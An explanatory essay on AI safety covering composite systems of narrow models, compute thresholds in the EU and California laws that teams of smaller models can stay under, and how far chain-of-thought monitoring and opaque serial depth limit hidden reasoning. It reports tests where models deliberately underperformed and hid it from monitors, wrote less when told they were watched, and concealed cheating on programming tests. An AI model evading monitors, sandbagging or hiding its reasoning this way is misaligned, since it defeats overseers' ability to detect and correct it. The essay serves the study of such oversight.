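A neural network split into gates is the simplest example of a dangerous whole made of harmless parts. Larger parts can combine in the same way. Suppose one service writes advertisements, another shows them to customers, and a third keeps the versions that sell the most. Each service has a limited job, but together they may settle on misleading claims, even though nobody asked for them and no service has deception as a goal.

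Drexler recognises this problem. He warns that services working together might behave like an agent with goals nobody intended, and says that how to avoid this needs further study. He also sees no clear line between a safe collection of services and a dangerous agent. People could use the services to build such an agent on purpose.

The names of a system's parts can also give false confidence about what the parts do. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. It has one network that represents the position, one that predicts what happens after a move, and one that judges the result. But the networks were trained together to choose good moves, so the prediction network only has to produce numbers that the other networks can use. People may not be able to read those numbers as future positions.

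Proponents still think people can build a safe whole by choosing how the parts connect. In Drexler's proposal, services stay fixed while in use, and developers test them separately before combining them. Several independent services can propose solutions, and others can look for faults in them. He thinks it would be hard for services with different knowledge and roles to cooperate in deceiving people. He also thinks avoiding bad combinations of stable parts is easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself.

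Large software projects and chip factories support the general idea, since people run these systems even though they have millions of parts and no individual fully understands them. But engineers can usually specify what each part should do and test whether it does it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a broadly capable language model. Models also need to make different mistakes to provide independent checks, and those that share most of their training often make the same ones.

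Ought suggests that a system could help preserve its own structure by having one part review every proposed change and reject any that improves results by blurring the roles of the other parts. Ought admits that this is fragile, since it protects only individual systems and needs a fairly clear line between parts with understandable roles and parts without them. Keep The Future Human raises the hope of mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, such as that people can always shut it down. It says such proofs are now possible for fairly short programs and simple properties, and that AI may extend them to much larger programs.

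Iterated amplification must preserve safety through two steps. According to *AGISF Week 4*, a safe model must remain safe when a person works with many copies of it, and the new model that learns from them must be safe too. A small fault in either step could carry over to the next round, so checking the first model thoroughly would not be enough.

### Compute thresholds for single models

Some laws use training computation as a sign of how capable a model might be. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.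 Developers of such models must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

Both laws count the training of each model, not the combined training of a team. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Training 14 such models separately would take slightly more than 10^25 operations in total, and training 139 would take slightly more than 10^26, but no single model would come near either threshold.

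Specialists trained from a shared model can also stay below the limit. Both laws count a model's earlier training as well as later changes to it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a shared model, then makes 16 copies and gives each about 7% more training, roughly the proportion that worked best for small specialists. Each copy's total, including the shared training, is then about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, although the whole project has used about 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold.

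Neither threshold counts the computation a team uses while working, even if it calls a small model millions of times. Iterated amplification is a partial exception under the European law, because the law's preamble counts computation used to generate artificial training data. This seems to include the answers that copies of a model produce for the next round of training.

If weaker models could replace a frontier model without loss, these thresholds would miss systems as capable as the ones they cover. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities, autonomy and the tools it can use. This could cover an unusually important model in a team, but the designation would apply only to that model, not to the team. The California law gives no agency a similar power, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions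 every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

So far, this gap probably matters little for the most capable systems. The best pool of small open models matched frontier models from 2025, and the larger successes of 2026 used frontier models as members. A threshold for single models is therefore still a reasonable way to find the systems that most need attention, though it becomes less useful as teams of smaller models improve.

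A limit on how much training a single model can receive would protect narrow tool AI from competition with undivided systems, but it would still allow a team of permitted models to become as capable as a banned one. Regulators could apply the limit to the total training of all the models in a team, but this would also cover many harmless combinations. Testing what the complete system can do would address the danger more directly, although regulators would have to decide which combinations of models and tools to test.

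## How much reasoning fits between readable steps

Several of the safety proposals depend on people being able to read what a system's parts send each other. A single frontier model already offers something similar when it writes a chain of thought, which splits its work into short computations with text in between. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people a chance to catch dangerous plans. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag signs of trouble before the model acts.

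Their argument rests on how information moves through a transformer. At each position in the text, a layer can use results from the layer below, at that position and earlier ones, but results never move back down. A calculation that stays inside the model therefore reaches the top layer after one pass, however long the text is. To continue it, the model has to write a token, which enters again at the bottom layer.

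A model has to write down some of its reasoning when a task needs more steps in a row than its layers allow. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand what it writes, because it learned to write from human text. They distinguish needing to think out loud from merely tending to. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, and some have announced their misbehaviour with phrases such as "Let's hack". A model with something to hide could stop writing out this optional reasoning, but it would still have to write out the steps it can't do silently.

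### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of calculations between points that people can read. To find it, they treat the whole system as a circuit, mark the readable points, such as tokens, and look for the longest path that doesn't pass through one. If several circuits of reasonable size compute the same function, they use the shallowest one.

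Counting layers would be simpler than measuring circuit depth, but it isn't clear what counts as a layer. A step that rescales the numbers might be its own layer or part of another, and an attention stage takes more sequential steps than a plain multiplication. Circuit depth depends only on the function the network computes, not on how engineers describe the network. It also connects to theorems showing that, under standard conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a common form of planning under uncertainty.

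The counting rules that gave the toy network a depth of nine also apply to Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only 512 tokens, and each layer takes 169 steps. The other four cover the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Reading in a token and choosing the next one adds 48, so the total is

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Depth at full context |
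|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | At most 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | At most 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | At most 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | At most 11,662 |

These figures are upper bounds. Any working circuit gives an upper bound on depth, but finding the shallowest one is probably impractical, so the true depths may be much lower. Most of the steps do little that resembles reasoning. In a 169-step layer of the 1B model, 124 steps only add up long lists of numbers, so 4,490 steps of computation are not comparable to an argument with 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the 1B model and 20 to the 27B model.

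### Designs that hide more

Other designs allow much longer runs of hidden reasoning. In this table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the internal vectors.

| Design | Longest hidden run grows roughly as |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors for K steps | K × L × (log T + log D) |
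| Model with lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a calculation can run along the entire text. A model that reasons in vectors feeds its last internal vector back in instead of a token. If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B did this 1,000 times before writing anything, its bound would rise to nearly 12 million. A model with unreadable memory can build on hidden results from earlier conversations, so the hidden calculation can grow longer each time. Looping a model's layers has a smaller effect when there are few loops. Sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers.

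The amount of reasoning that fits between readable steps in Google's DiffusionGemma depends almost entirely on whether its intermediate states count as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing the current tokens and a vector for each position from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares the bound on this reasoning with that of the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if people can't read the intermediate states and 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if they can. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its bound about ten times Gemma 4's.

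To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to a few candidate tokens. Keeping only candidates with a probability of at least 3% didn't lower the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science. Most of those candidates were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or at something similar. This favours the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, and monitors could read it about as well as they could read Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that a model trained differently might use its vectors in far less readable ways.

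Readable snapshots also don't show how a model got from one to the next. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, without showing why it changed.

### What a team of smaller models reveals

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the idea to teams. According to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a team of ordinary models that communicates only in text has the hidden depth of a single forward pass, however many members it has. For a standard transformer, its rule of thumb is

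layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. This gives lower figures than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method because it counts more work as a single step.

The rule gives a depth of 6,880 for a model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. For a model with 20 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and the same context, it gives 1,560. A chain of the smaller models therefore has to produce text more than four times as often for the same amount of serial work. If 20 of the smaller models passed vectors to each other in series instead of text, their hidden runs would join into a single run of about 31,200 steps. For the same reason, spreading a model's layers over many chips doesn't make its reasoning easier to read.

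Using smaller models lowers the depth bound by less than their size suggests. Gemma 3 1B has about one twenty-seventh of the 27B model's parameters but more than a third of its depth bound. Training a model more narrowly can make it weaker, but doesn't change its depth. Dividing layers into experts doesn't reliably lower depth either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it does, based on a mixture-of-experts model with a bound of 4,096, but that model had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens. In the comparison by Engels and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had a bound of 21,235, higher than the 13,750 of a dense version with more parameters.

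Depth also doesn't measure work done in parallel. In one pass, a wide network could evaluate a thousand possible moves at once and write down only the one it chose. Finding the best move adds about ten steps to the depth. Smaller members can do less of this hidden work in each call, but depth doesn't reflect that advantage.

### What a model can do without writing

A few thousand steps may be enough for a great deal of reasoning. With enough working space, an 80-layer transformer is deep enough to find a route among billions of points. Nobody knows how many steps a harmful plan needs, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. An AI system that controls a company's payments could do serious damage with one bad transfer.

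The number of steps also doesn't directly limit what a model knows or recognises. A chess master can see at a glance a move that a beginner would have to work out. Training can similarly turn a long calculation into a pattern the model recognises.

Test results for GPT-6 Astra suggest how large this effect can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as a time horizon, the time humans need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

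Extra depth probably explains little of such a jump. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement but doubts OpenAI's view that greater capability alone made Astra harder to monitor. He thinks the change is too large for that, and points to reports that Astra loops some of its computation. OpenAI's explanation would mean that models can learn to do much more reasoning without writing it out, with hardly any change in depth, while Mowshowitz's would mean that even a small change in design may matter a great deal. In either case, a bound based on depth would have given little warning.

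Anyone choosing models for a readable team should therefore test what each can do without writing out its reasoning, as well as count its layers. Weaker models look easier to monitor by that test. On mathematics, a team of GPT-5.6 Sols would have to write out many steps that Astra can apparently do internally.

### How far the text can be trusted

A low depth guarantees only that long reasoning passes through text. Redwood Research counts text as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, even if later training has made it hard to follow. Researchers have to test separately whether the text reveals what the model is doing.

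To score how well a monitor detects a behaviour, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the monitor's success rate on cases with the behaviour by its success rate on cases without it. A monitor that catches 90% of the first and clears 80% of the second scores 0.72. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

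Astra was worse in this respect. When the UK institute asked the models to obey a constraint on how they wrote their chains of thought, Astra did so in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Astra's reasoning was also more compressed and had more unclear phrases. OpenAI told both models to deliberately underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read only the chain of thought. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

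In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

Astra did much worse at hiding reasoning that it had to write down. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve during ordinary programming work, each chosen to take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. This is the best evidence for the argument from necessity, because the tasks required written reasoning and the monitor could detect it.

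However, the monitor knew what kind of task to look for, and mathematics is hard to disguise. Mowshowitz compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can't write down the plot but can still note the train times. A model could likewise use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and do the rest without writing it down.

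Written reasoning can also have little to do with the answer that follows. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on graduate-level science questions. Only 41.9% of its chains of thought contained a passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. The rest may still have been useful, since many small effects could add up, but reading them may reveal little about why the model chose its answer.

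Pressure to save tokens makes this worse. When Anwar and colleagues trained the same model to reason more briefly, a judge's rating of the completeness and clarity of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A team of models faces the same pressure because every message costs money to write and read.

They could undo part of the damage with a reward for informative reasoning. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for one chain is

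log (p / q),

where p is the probability of its answer given that chain, and q is the average probability of the same answer over all the chains for that question. A chain scores well if it makes its own answer much more likely than the others do. This training recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. It also helped with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the model cheated much less often, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

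Messages between team members may be less candid than one model's private notes. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the chain of thought itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. It gives this as one reason OpenAI's ability to rely on reading the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". In a team, much of the reasoning that people hope to read consists of such messages.

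Developers could check for hidden content by having another model paraphrase each message before passing it on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this test for chains of thought. If a paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but performance drops, the original may have carried information that people can't see. The drop could also have another cause, such as unfamiliar wording, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a little retraining first. Paraphrasing can't reveal anything that a member worked out but left out of its message.
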